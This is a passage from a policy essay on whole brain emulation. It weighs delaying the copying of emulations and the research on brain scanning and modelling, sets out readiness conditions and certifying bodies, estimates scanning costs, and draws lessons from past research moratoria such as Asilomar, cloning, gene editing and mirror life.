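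Roughly 60 million people die each year. Someone who thinks an emulation would be the dying person living on will see every year of delay as a loss on that scale. Bostrom accepts that counting only people who already exist favours speed, because advanced technology might save them. Hanson lists survival among the reasons to hurry, since emulations who are not poor need never die, but adds that it becomes a reason not to hurry if uploading really kills the person.

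The loss from waiting is smaller than the death toll suggests, at least early on. If every AI chip on Earth ran emulations today, there would be a thousand copies, or one for every 60,000 people who die in a year. Schons's first human models would preserve nobody's memories, so delaying them would not directly harm the dying. A scan that captures the person can also be stored until a licence and a computer are available, and the person would notice no gap.

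People who die before anyone can scan or reliably preserve their brains are lost for good, whatever the copy cap later becomes. A cap on running copies makes scanned people wait, which harms them little as long as somebody keeps their files safe and the law eventually lets them run. This is a strong reason to delay the release of emulations but not scanning.

The same concern for existing people can also be a reason to wait. The notes in the *Superintelligence* guide point out that once a society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, its members have much more to lose in a catastrophe and should be warier of trading safety for speed. Hanson, however, thinks a richer civilisation is harder to destroy and that emulations would survive a biological disaster especially well. Waiting would delay that protection. Neither he nor Bostrom quantifies this trade-off, and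 it would be hard to do so without assuming the answer.

The table sets out when each kind of delay helps and when it harms.

| Condition | Slowing the research | Slowing release after emulation works |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock grows fast | Harms: a bigger first day, with no experience gained | Helps while the cap holds; a breach gets worse each year |
| Computing is the last input to mature | Little use: cost already limits the number of copies | Little need at first |
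| Cell modelling is the last input to mature | Harms: a sudden start on more chips | Helps: supplies the time that the breakthrough didn't |
| Partial emulations speed up dangerous AI | Helps, mainly for research on learning | No effect: the knowledge is already out |
| AI arrives first and works more cheaply | Does little for wages | Helps protect copies and settle their legal standing |
| Nobody builds rules during the wait | Harms | Harms |
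| People are dying who could have been scanned | Harms: the loss is permanent | Small cost if scanning and storage continue |

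## Deciding which rules must exist before copying begins

A legal hold on copying gives governments time, but if they promise only to wait "until institutions can govern copying", a minister can't tell when to lift the hold. Firms that want to copy will claim that the institutions are ready, people who fear copying will claim that they never can be, and nobody could prove either side wrong. The promise is usable only as a list of readiness conditions, each a rule or an institution that a named body can inspect to determine whether it works.

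Nobody seems to have published a list of rules that must exist before copying begins. The closest is a set of questions about emulated animals and people that Sandberg raised in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) and discussed again in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. If one party to a contract is copied, does the contract bind both versions? Is the copy still married? Is it guilty of a crime that its original committed before the copying? Does it own a share of the original's property, and does a backup that isn't running own one too? Questions like these suggest seven checkable conditions.

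### Seven conditions and who could certify them

A copy cannot consent before it exists, so the original has to agree beforehand. A civil registry, the sort of office that records births, could store the agreement and list each running copy. To check the register, inspectors would make surprise visits to randomly chosen data centres and compare the number of emulations running there with the number registered. This is easy while a copy needs 20,000 chips, because each copy then draws about 13 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes. The philosopher Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, suggests monitoring energy use to find secret laboratories, but this would stop working if engineers learned to compress an emulation onto a few chips.

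A signed agreement is weak evidence that the copy's life is bearable. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that one unusually compliant person could copy herself to create an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented. They want the law to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives. The registry would therefore also need to have copies interviewed, some months after they start, by people the owner doesn't pay. Even then, an owner could restore a contented earlier version the night before the interview, so the interviews are useful only with a reliable log of every restart.

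Somebody also has to be liable for each copy's running costs and debts. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think any society would then restrict births, because a few people would otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond that covers the child's needs, or the state might hand out permits by quota. A financial regulator could certify a similar bond for copies, as regulators already do for nuclear decommissioning funds. Before certifying it, the regulator would want to see the money held in a separate account and a real or rehearsed bankruptcy in which the creator's copies keep running or go safely into storage. At about $350 million a year, running one copy for five years would take a bond of $1.75 billion, so early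 bonds would probably cover only storage. Debts are harder to assign. The lawyer's copy in Hanson's argument borrowed the price of its computer, and if that copy is itself copied, a commercial court will have to decide which of the two owes the rest of the loan.

Legal status covers marriage, guilt and property. A statute could address all three and still be struck down at the first challenge, so the best certification would be a final judgment from the country's highest court. Most courts decide only real disputes, so that judgment would come after the first copy. Canada is an exception, because its government can put a question to the Supreme Court in advance. For voting, an electoral commission could certify that its roll had handled copies correctly in a small real election. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any such rule by asking whether people would accept it for human beings who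 could duplicate themselves. They note that some digital minds may differ from humans enough to justify different treatment, but that emulations do not.

Rules on deletion and stored scans matter because Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners often erase obsolete minds and replace them with more profitable ones. It is still an open question whether ending one version counts as killing while others keep running, according to *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper. Sandberg also worries that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged people to whom the researchers owe care, and it is unclear whether the researchers could store such a person and try again. An inspectorate like those that oversee animal experiments could certify that this condition is met by checking a complete log of starts, pauses and deletions, and by checking that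 stored files still match the digital fingerprints taken when they were stored.

Storing an emulation would cost too little to justify deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the running budget of today's AI systems on preserving their states. The same share of an emulation's running budget would be $350,000 a year, while archiving a file of one to three petabytes, at a dollar per terabyte per month, would cost $12,000 to $36,000 a year.

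Of the conditions, machine security is the one for which the evidence can only be weakest. A national cyber security agency could hire attackers, give them an ordinary employee's access and have them try to remove or alter a copy. Failure would show only that those attackers failed that year, so any certificate should expire quickly. The result would also affect how openly researchers should work. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open methods and code make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean tentatively towards openness. Sandberg would also give emulated people ownership or legal protection of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body.

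A copy that is a person in one country may be somebody's property in the next, so recognition across borders takes at least two governments. A treaty secretariat could certify that recognition, but one country enforcing another's ruling about a copy would be far better evidence than signatures on a treaty. Chomanski would like emulations to choose their citizenship, so that countries compete to protect them in return for their taxes. He also sees a risk that countries will instead narrow the definition of abuse to attract emulation research, and says he isn't sure how to solve it. Bostrom and Shulman add that a group of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, which Shulman calls a superorganism, could spread across several countries and survive anything one state did to it.

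The last condition is a body that can suspend a project, and it's the easiest to test. The body orders a project to pause every copy, and the legislature's auditors time the response and inspect the machines to confirm that the copies have stopped. A paused copy would notice nothing, so the test could actually pause the copies, without warning.

### Why certified institutions may still fail

Chomanski doubts most of these bodies. He defines a person as vulnerable to someone when she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Throughout its life, an emulation is vulnerable in this way to whoever controls its computer. He rejects a ban, which could drive the work onto a black market, and he also rejects having no restrictions. He considers licences for creators, monitoring, and punishment as intermediate options.

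He then looks at how similar institutions perform. Interest groups could capture licensing. Several studies of child protection investigations found no effect on children's wellbeing. Scholars lack workable criteria for judging whether the review boards that approve research on human subjects protect anybody. His general complaint is that the officials are as self-interested and ignorant as the people they supervise. The criticism of review boards is the most useful for a readiness test, because it suggests that legislators should decide how to measure success before they create the body, while nobody's job depends on the result.

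Chomanski himself prefers private protection agencies. Emulations would hire an agency with some of their earnings and switch if it served them badly. This would probably fail when it was most needed. The first copies could not pay for their own computing, let alone protection. Later, if wages fall to the cost of running a copy, copies that buy protection will lose work to those that go without. The scheme also requires that a copy be able to sign a contract and leave its owner's machines, so the legal-status condition must be met first. Chomanski calls the scheme a sketch and leaves open which protections would work.

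### How many copies make each rule urgent

In an election decided by 5,000 votes, 100 copies of one voter who all backed the losing candidate would cut the margin to 4,900, while 10,000 would make the loser win by 5,000. A rule on copies' votes is therefore needed before their number reaches the margin of the closest election they can vote in. The margin in a national contest may be thousands, but the British parliamentary seat of North East Fife was held by two votes in 2017. A cap of 100 copies would protect a national election but not a small constituency where all 100 had registered.

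Limited computing power postpones the larger problem, since 10,000 voting copies would need ten times the AI chips that exist today. Over a long delay, however, the supply of chips would catch up.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share their own vote with them, so that 10,000 copies and their original would have one vote between them. This is fair when the copies are made but looks less fair thirty years later, when they have led separate lives. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* thought that giving every copy a vote would lead to tight limits on the number of legal copies, and that the alternative was a huge majority without votes. Bostrom and Shulman similarly conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate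 the creation of minds.

Welfare payments become a problem as the number of copies grows. Bostrom expected unlimited copying to bankrupt them. Shulman and Bostrom later add that an equal payment to everyone would fall below what a human needs to live. Paying according to how much each recipient benefits would send the money to the minds that are cheapest to support, since the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind going for a year. They see no way to avoid both problems without favouring humans or restricting reproduction, and they say a universal safety net needs limits on reproduction in the short run rather than the very long run.

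The numbers in the table are rough, and use the running costs given earlier.

| Copies running | Rule that becomes urgent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consent, legal identity, deletion, security, power to suspend | The copy already shares a past, a bank account and perhaps a spouse with its original |
| 1, if it moves abroad | Recognition across borders | The copy could lose its rights in transit |
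| About 50 | Liability for running costs | Keeping 50 abandoned copies running would cost a government about $17.5 billion a year |
| From 2 to several thousand | Votes | The threshold is the margin of the closest election that copies can enter |
| Millions | Access to welfare payments | At $10,000 each, a million copies cost $10 billion a year and 100 million cost $1 trillion |

Most of the rules on the list are needed by the time the first copy is made, which weakens the idea that a government can start small and write the rules as it goes. Only the rules about the number of copies can wait.

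Rules that count copies have to include those run in the laboratory. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation, Emma, that a company builds around 2080 by combining scans of thousands of volunteers. Before releasing her to customers, the company runs her for about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years, erasing her memory and adjusting her mind whenever she makes an undesirable choice. At natural speed, that would take an average of about five million copies running at once. A law that counted only copies on the market would miss all of them. Bradley and Saad don't offer the story as a forecast, and present hardware is nowhere near able to run Emma this way.

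### How long rule-making takes

Two cases suggest that institutions of this kind take between about seven and thirteen years.

The first IVF baby, conceived by fertilising an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. The British government waited four years, until 1982, to appoint a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority with legal powers, and doctors and the Medical Research Council set up a voluntary authority in the meantime. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, and the new authority began licensing in August 1991, thirteen years after the birth.

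The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, with duties for high-risk systems to follow in 2026 and 2027. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the rest, at least six years and seven months after the proposal. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards weren't ready. The technology also changed while the legislators worked. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they had to add rules for general-purpose models to the proposal.

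Bans can be introduced much faster than new institutions. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that an embryo made by cloning fell outside the 1990 Act, because the Act defined an embryo by fertilisation. Within three weeks, Parliament made it a crime to implant such an embryo in a woman. A legislature can therefore wait until quite late to put a hold on copying, but it must set up the registry and the inspectors earlier. The episode also shows that a definition written for one method can fail to cover a later one. The same thing happens in Bradley and Saad's story, where governments ban AI models above a certain level but the ban doesn't cover emulations, so the emulation company complies throughout.

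Two cases are a small sample, and both involved contested technologies in democracies. Emulation would probably frighten legislators more than IVF did, so they might act faster. If they began only when the first copy ran, though, the hold would last seven to thirteen years. With computing power doubling yearly, the chip stock would grow between 128-fold and 8,000-fold before the rules were ready. Legislators would do better to start once there is a convincing mouse emulation, which should come years before a human one.

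### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

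Sandberg told Live Science that society should look ahead before the technology is perfected. He also said that reasoning alone won't settle whether software can suffer, and that finding out may require building a human emulation and asking it. Bostrom and Shulman write that institutions able to regulate dangerous AI innovations may need to be in place early in the transition to advanced AI, if not before it. They also write that calling for government regulation of digital minds would be premature given current knowledge, and advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. These positions are compatible if the early work develops ideas and expertise and binding law comes later. Bostrom and Shulman did not work out the steps in between. Someone writing as one of them in the LessWrong thread *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* called the text the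 wreckage of an abandoned book project.

Pure delay leaves a government on the side of the dilemma where it knows too little, with animals as its only evidence. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that researchers will very likely emulate simple organisms such as the roundworm first. Animal emulations could test several of the seven conditions. A registry could practise counting emulated mice, and attackers could test security by trying to steal them. Sandberg's "better safe than sorry" rule, which assumes that an emulated animal may feel what the real one feels, would give inspectors something to enforce. But emulated mice couldn't test rules about debt, marriage or voting.

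Staging lets a few copies run while copying is still easy to control. Courts would learn a lot about marriage, guilt and deletion from a hundred copies, but very little about wages or elections, because effects on those appear only with more copies than the early stages allow. Each stage also creates people, so if copies have legal status, a government cannot simply withdraw them as it would recall a faulty product. If they can vote, they will use their votes when it tries. Entrenchment could therefore set in at a much smaller scale than it does for cars or social networks.

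Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For copying, this favours conditions that test an ability, such as counting copies or pausing a project, over conditions that require a final answer about what a copy is owed. A government that can count copies and pause projects can later change its rules on votes for copies. Without a register of copies, it cannot tell whether anyone is obeying those rules, however well they are written.

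### A date or a condition

A hold can end on a fixed date, set by what lawyers call a sunset clause, or when somebody certifies that the conditions are met. A sunset clause is simple and hard to dispute, and it stops a temporary ban from becoming permanent by neglect. But the ban can expire before the conditions are met. The United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. For copying, a known date would make this problem worse, because firms could stockpile scans and chips for years and launch as soon as the ban ended. Lawmakers can also remove the expiry date. In 2001 Congress gave several surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made most of them permanent.

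A delay that ends when a condition is met gives stockpilers no deadline, and it suits a situation in which nobody knows how long the institutions will take. Bradley and Saad would delay the development of any system that, like Emma, merits moral consideration "unless and until such ethical issues are resolved". They don't say who would decide when the issues are resolved, and Sandberg expects people to disagree about whether software can suffer. If resolving the issues requires agreement, the delay has no end, although Bradley and Saad don't rule out an ethical way of building such systems.

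A moratorium may continue even after scientists meet the condition set for ending it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and to reconsider the decision by 1990, after an assessment of whale stocks. Its scientists devised a safe method of setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994. The members then failed to agree on inspections, and the moratorium still stands. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Opponents of copying could prolong a hold on emulations in a similar way, with less effort, by refusing to fund the registry whose success would end the hold.

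The opposite failure occurs when the people judging whether a condition has been met want it to be met. In 2019 the British government suspended fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, in England until there was compelling new evidence that it was safe. A new government lifted the suspension in September 2022, although the British Geological Survey had just reported that predicting the resulting earthquakes remained a scientific challenge. The next prime minister restored the suspension a month later. The condition was reasonable, but ministers both set it and decided whether it had been met.

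When the European Commission first proposed postponing the high-risk duties, it combined a condition with a deadline. The duties would start once the Commission confirmed that the supporting standards were available, and no later than the two dates that are now law. Legislators kept the dates and dropped the condition. For copying, a combination works better if the date forces a public vote on the certifiers' reports and does not itself permit copying. The most important part of the clause is then what happens if the legislature fails to vote, because firms that want to copy can get their way by causing a stalemate if the hold lapses, and their opponents can do so if it continues.

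Lapsing is the more dangerous default for conditions that must be met before the first copy, because nobody can undo a person's existence. For later conditions the choice is closer, because a long stalemate also gives the chip stock time to grow. A legislature could lower the stakes by tying each condition to the number of copies at which it matters. An unsettled rule on votes would then delay the five-thousandth copy but not the fiftieth.

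## Slowing brain scanning and brain modelling

A pause on copying applies only to people who already have a working emulation. A government could also act years earlier by slowing laboratories' work on brain scanning or brain modelling. To do this, it would need a practical way to influence that work, such as restricting sales of a machine that few firms make, requiring permits, limiting funding, or persuading a small group of researchers.

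### What it takes to scan one human brain

The fastest electron microscopes record only 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong memo whose author used the AI model Claude for many of the rough calculations, estimates that twenty microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

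That estimate holds up fairly well. The memo describes the scan of a mouse brain as if it had already been done, but the figure is a projection, and the Wellcome Trust's version of it, which Schons cites, allows five years instead of four. Zanichelli and colleagues put the images of a mouse brain at one exabyte and those of a human brain at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which is 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. Combining that ratio with the range of four to five years gives 160,000 to 280,000 microscope-years. The memo also assumes the top recording speed, and at 100 million voxels a second the total is closer to 380,000. On the memo's figure, finishing in five years would take 38,000 machines, which would cost between $19 billion and $380 billion at $0.5 million to $10 million each.

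Expansion microscopy, which uses the swelling gel that Schons points to, doesn't need an electron microscope. Technicians soak a block of preserved brain in the gel's ingredients, anchor the brain's proteins to the gel, soften the tissue and add water. After two rounds the block is 16 to 24 times wider, so details that were 20 nanometres apart are at least 320 nanometres apart. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes also show which receptor proteins a synapse has, which electron microscopes mostly can't do.

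In its best demonstration so far, the method took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate a human brain would need about 900,000 microscope-years, more than with electron microscopy. The memo's figure of 16,000 instruments for one year assumes that engineers can combine this preparation with a faster microscope, which records 56 times as many voxels a second but at too coarse a resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues also attribute the fine resolution and the high speed to separate systems. If reading enough proteins took four rounds of staining, the project would need 64,000 instruments for that year.

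### How visible a scan would be

A one-year scan at the memo's figure would be hard to hide. Manufacturers now sell perhaps a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant types a year, by the author's rough estimate. Building the instruments and processing the tissue would take 1,500 to 4,000 people, at least three times the number now working on emulation worldwide. The images would fill 16 to 22 exabytes even after the best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues report, and renting that storage costs around $4–5 billion a year.

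The laboratory itself would be less conspicuous than the memo suggests. A one-millimetre block that swells sixteenfold is 1.6 centimetres across, not the 16 centimetres given in the memo, so all the gel in process at any moment would fill about 27 litres rather than 25 to 30 cubic metres.

A project could also scan more slowly. Preserved tissue keeps, so 1,600 instruments could do in ten years what 16,000 do in one. Instruments are also improving. According to Zanichelli and colleagues' web summary, data-gathering capacity has grown roughly fivefold a decade since the 1980s. If that trend continues, the number of instruments needed would fall from 16,000 as follows.

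| When the scan starts | One-year scan | Five-year scan | Ten-year scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the memo's method first works | 16,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Ten years later | 3,200 | 640 | 320 |
| Twenty years later | 640 | 130 | 64 |

The figure of 16,000 already assumes progress that hasn't happened, so the numbers in the lower rows may be reached later than the table shows. But 64 microscopes would fit in one university building, so watching for large orders of microscopes will probably stop working as a way to police scanning within a few decades.

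For now, correcting the traced neurons is a bigger obstacle. Experts working on the human cubic millimetre needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year. Even with the eightyfold saving from Google's tracing software, it would take almost two million people. E11 Bio (2024), the nonprofit developing protein barcodes for neurons, attributes more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome to this proofreading, although the share is 86% to 95% in the estimates it lists.

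This obstacle could disappear quickly. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on fish, and a chart in Zanichelli and colleagues' summary projects about $1 by 2030. At the pace since 1986, another hundredfold fall would take more than thirty years, so the projection depends on software taking over nearly all the proofreading. If it does, the main barrier to scanning will disappear without any government decision.

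### Funding, tissue, publication, equipment and staff

Withholding funding is the simplest way to slow the work, because it needs no law. Zanichelli and colleagues think a human emulation would take a coalition of governments, charities and companies on the scale of CERN. They put global funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year. That looks too low, since the US government's BRAIN Initiative alone received about $680 million in 2023, but funding for emulation specifically is scarcer, probably in the low tens of millions. A few agencies and charities could therefore delay the mouse connectome, for which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wants the infrastructure in place by 2033. Doing so would also delay research on the wiring faults that may underlie epilepsy, autism and schizophrenia, which uses the same maps.

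Withholding funding might delay human emulation very little. The memo calculates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring it forward by only about nine days, assuming advanced AI arrives first and redoes most of the work. Withholding $100 million should then delay it by about nine days. If AI stalls, the money matters much more, because a billion dollars is decades of the field's current spending.

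Privately funded companies also don't depend on public grants. Flourish, a start-up that designs AI inspired by the brain, raised $500 million in June 2026, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes one of its neuroscientists, who hopes to collect data that will reveal the brain's "core algorithm". Cutting public grants would not reduce Flourish's funding and would make it easier for the company to recruit.

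Requiring approval to scan human tissue is the control that most directly targets emulation. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during surgery for epilepsy. A legislature could require a permit for imaging more than one cubic centimetre of human brain at that resolution. That threshold would be about a thousand times the largest existing sample, so almost no medical researchers would need a permit, but less than a thousandth of the whole brain that an emulation needs. Requiring fresh approval for every post-mortem sample would do much more harm, because research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease depends on the tens of thousands of specimens in brain banks.

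The threshold would have to apply to a project's total across all donors. Schons expects the first human models to pool data from many people, and a project that took one cubic centimetre from each of 1,200 donors would have a brain's worth. The threshold would also delay only the last step. Laboratories would go on perfecting the method in mice and monkeys, so the human scan could start soon after the rule was relaxed, when more chips would be available to run the resulting model. Existing law provides only a partial basis for such a rule. Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent and a licence for storing dead people's tissue for research, but the main US federal rules on human research protect only the living.

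Journals and data archives could hold back methods and maps. That would delay imitators more than discoverers, and it would hurt small medical groups most, since they can't afford to make their own maps. The fly connectome became useful through open sharing. Volunteers and staff spent 33 person-years proofreading it, and other laboratories then built models on the result. Secrecy would also take away outsiders' best evidence of how close anyone is to an emulation. An earlier attempt to withhold research failed. In December 2011 a US biosecurity board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed itself within four months, and both papers appeared in full.

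In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a reader who favours brain mapping says that basic research that might lead to cheap uranium enrichment is legal everywhere, and that nobody has the job of checking for it. He adds that the United States failed, both in practice and in court, to control exports of an encryption algorithm. The author replies that the law isn't the only tool, since treaties, professional norms and social stigma could make people afraid to share certain ideas. He thinks this would gain a good deal of time, though not an unlimited amount. The reader thinks such a consensus is very unlikely, because almost nobody worried about advanced AI until it seemed close.

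Equipment controls would work best against electron microscopes. Only a handful of firms make the fastest ones, so export licences could delay brain scanning by this method by years. But the controls would also affect chip makers, who use electron microscopes to find defects, and medical researchers, who use them to study viruses and tumours. Expansion microscopy weakens this control because it uses light microscopes instead. The faster models it needs cost $175,000 to $250,000 and consist mainly of a laser, some optics, a camera and a moving stage. Restricting them would harm cancer research and most of cell biology. X-ray imaging of brains would be easier to ration, since it needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a stadium. Several dozen exist, most of them publicly owned, and committees decide who may use them. So far, though, X-rays have resolved individual synapses only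 under special laboratory conditions.

Finally, a government could try to slow the field by reducing its workforce. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, or at most 5,000 if neighbouring fields count, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that one person's presence or absence can change the field's course. If 50 left, the field would lose about a tenth of its direct workforce, along with skills that take years of laboratory work to learn. But most of the 500 presumably chose this work because they want it to succeed. Those who did leave would have the training in microscopy and machine learning that Flourish and the AI companies pay for. The other 4,500 or so, in neighbouring fields, mostly study how circuits produce movement, sight or seizures, and a rule against "emulation research" would either not cover them or stop their work for no good reason.

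### Baum's case for holding off

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considers a slowdown in *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American essay on Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He thinks Hanson is too optimistic about humans living off their investments, because cleverer emulations should find a way to take that income. He also worries that emulations might not be conscious, in which case replacing humanity with them would destroy what makes life worth living. Emulations might handle climate change or nuclear weapons better than people do, but in Hanson's scenario they live in a few giant cities, where a few bombs could kill them all.

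Baum concludes that the balance of risks and benefits is unclear, and that there is a case for holding off on neuroscience and imaging until people know whether emulation is a good idea. But he notes that those fields have many other uses, most of them good, including medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection. He judges that the benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term, but that some lines of research may eventually need restricting.

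He doesn't say how to recognise that moment. One workable test is whether a line of research still has much use apart from emulation. Mapping a cubic millimetre of cortex passes easily. Mapping all 86 billion neurons of one person is harder to justify on medical grounds, because a researcher studying schizophrenia would usually learn more from the same few regions in a hundred patients. The test would protect nearly everything on Baum's list. That list includes progress in AI, which is now contested as a benefit for other reasons.

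### Wiring diagrams first, learning rules later

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, would speed up one part of brain research and slow another, rather than delay all of it, for reasons that concern AI. He divides the brain into two systems. The cortex, the cerebellum and some other regions run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem have other functions, including producing the innate drives behind hunger and compassion.

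Byrnes wants researchers to understand the brain's drives long before they understand its learning algorithms. If the order were reversed, engineers would have algorithms powerful enough for human-level AI without knowing how to make it care about anybody. He complains that neuroscience is going in the wrong order, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and the regions that work with it.

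Connectomics suits his plan because a wiring diagram is more useful for understanding the drives than the cortex. In the cortex, it mostly records what one animal has already learned, as a trained AI's parameters do, and gives only indirect evidence of how the learning happened. The drives depend on many small circuits, each wired for its own job, so a diagram helps a great deal. The commenter who defends mapping under the LessWrong article counts a few thousand groups of neurons in this part of the brain. Researchers carefully characterise about ten a year, a pace at which the job would take centuries. Marblestone and Payne make a related case for more mapping in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal aimed at policymakers. They object that the cubic millimetres mapped so far leave out the deep structures that matter most for reward, self-control and social life.

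The LessWrong article repeats the warning that real progress leaks to AI developers, though with less confidence about connectomics. It also cautions against judging projects one at a time, because AI safety researchers often said their work would greatly improve safety while speeding AI up only slightly, and grantmakers who believed them funded harmful work. The article compares the choice to a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal somewhere but the buyer can't tell which car.

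The defender's best answer is that the leak has largely happened already. Thousands of small studies have described the cortex's repeating circuits, so mapping the whole brain would measure more of the same thing. He admits that some risk remains and thinks only a large benefit could justify accepting it. His argument seems right for wiring diagrams, but it is a weaker defence of research on learning, where much less is known.

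Slowing research on learning would be difficult, however. To find out how neurons change, a laboratory grows them in a dish, stimulates them, preserves them and measures their molecules. Researchers run the same kinds of experiment to study memory loss, addiction and depression, and drug companies use similar cultures to test treatments. An emulation project would differ only in scale. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but leaves open how many an emulation needs. A funder could decline to pay for the largest programmes, but an inspector who visited one laboratory could not tell its work from ordinary neuroscience.

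Byrnes's order of work also has a drawback for anyone whose main worry is copying. It would leave complete human wiring diagrams in storage before anyone could run them, the order Hanson thought most disruptive. Byrnes likes the idea because emulation might then arrive at almost the same time as AI built on the brain's algorithms.

### What four research moratoria show

Scientists have deliberately paused research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). The letter covered giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. It had no legal force, but laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules graded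 by risk, and in June 1976 the NIH turned these into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The pause had lasted seven months, and the official rules came almost two years after the letter.

No one is known to have broken the pause. The first well-known breach of the guidelines came in 1977, when a San Francisco team racing to isolate the insulin gene used a carrier molecule the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material, and a reporter at *Science* made the breach public months later. Scientists gave up little money by pausing in 1974, because the genetic engineering industry barely existed. Genentech, the company that first made human insulin in bacteria, started two months before the guidelines came out.

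Human reproductive cloning has been off limits for much longer. After Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. Dozens of countries later passed bans, though the United States never enacted a federal one. In the 29 years since Dolly was announced, nobody has proved that a cloned child was born. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement called the Raelians, made the best-known claim. It announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never allowed a DNA test. A test would have settled the matter in days, so a cloned child is easy to confirm once somebody knows which child to test. Companies gave up little profit by not cloning people. Clonaid advertised a price of about $200,000, but few people wanted the service, and the method was very inefficient. When Chinese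 scientists cloned monkeys, in work they announced in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos and got two surviving infants.

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that its descendants inherit the change, is a less encouraging precedent. An international summit declared in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to use the technique for a pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018, just after a reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found his trial's entry in a Chinese registry, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans or the pregnancy but had not told the public. A third child with edited DNA was born later, and at the end of 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison.

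In March 2019 eighteen researchers from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on making gene-edited children, after which each country would decide openly for itself. Governments did not adopt it, though more than 70 countries already prohibited the practice. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. That same year at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, began work aimed at editing embryos safely. Preventive raised about $30 million, some of it from Sam Altman of OpenAI, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had looked at countries where the practice is legal. The company says it will do only laboratory research until it can show the technique is safe. The medical market is modest because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid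 passing it on by testing embryos. Investors may be hoping for a larger market in non-medical traits that parents want, and the norm against making gene-edited children has come under more strain as that prospect has grown.

The newest pause concerns mirror life, meaning bacteria built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in every known organism. Immune systems might fail to recognise such cells. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should try to make one and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. Twenty-two months later no breach is publicly known, but no inspectorate exists to find one, and a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away anyway. The scientists did not oppose work on mirror molecules, because these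 may make long-lasting drugs, so almost nobody had to give up a product.

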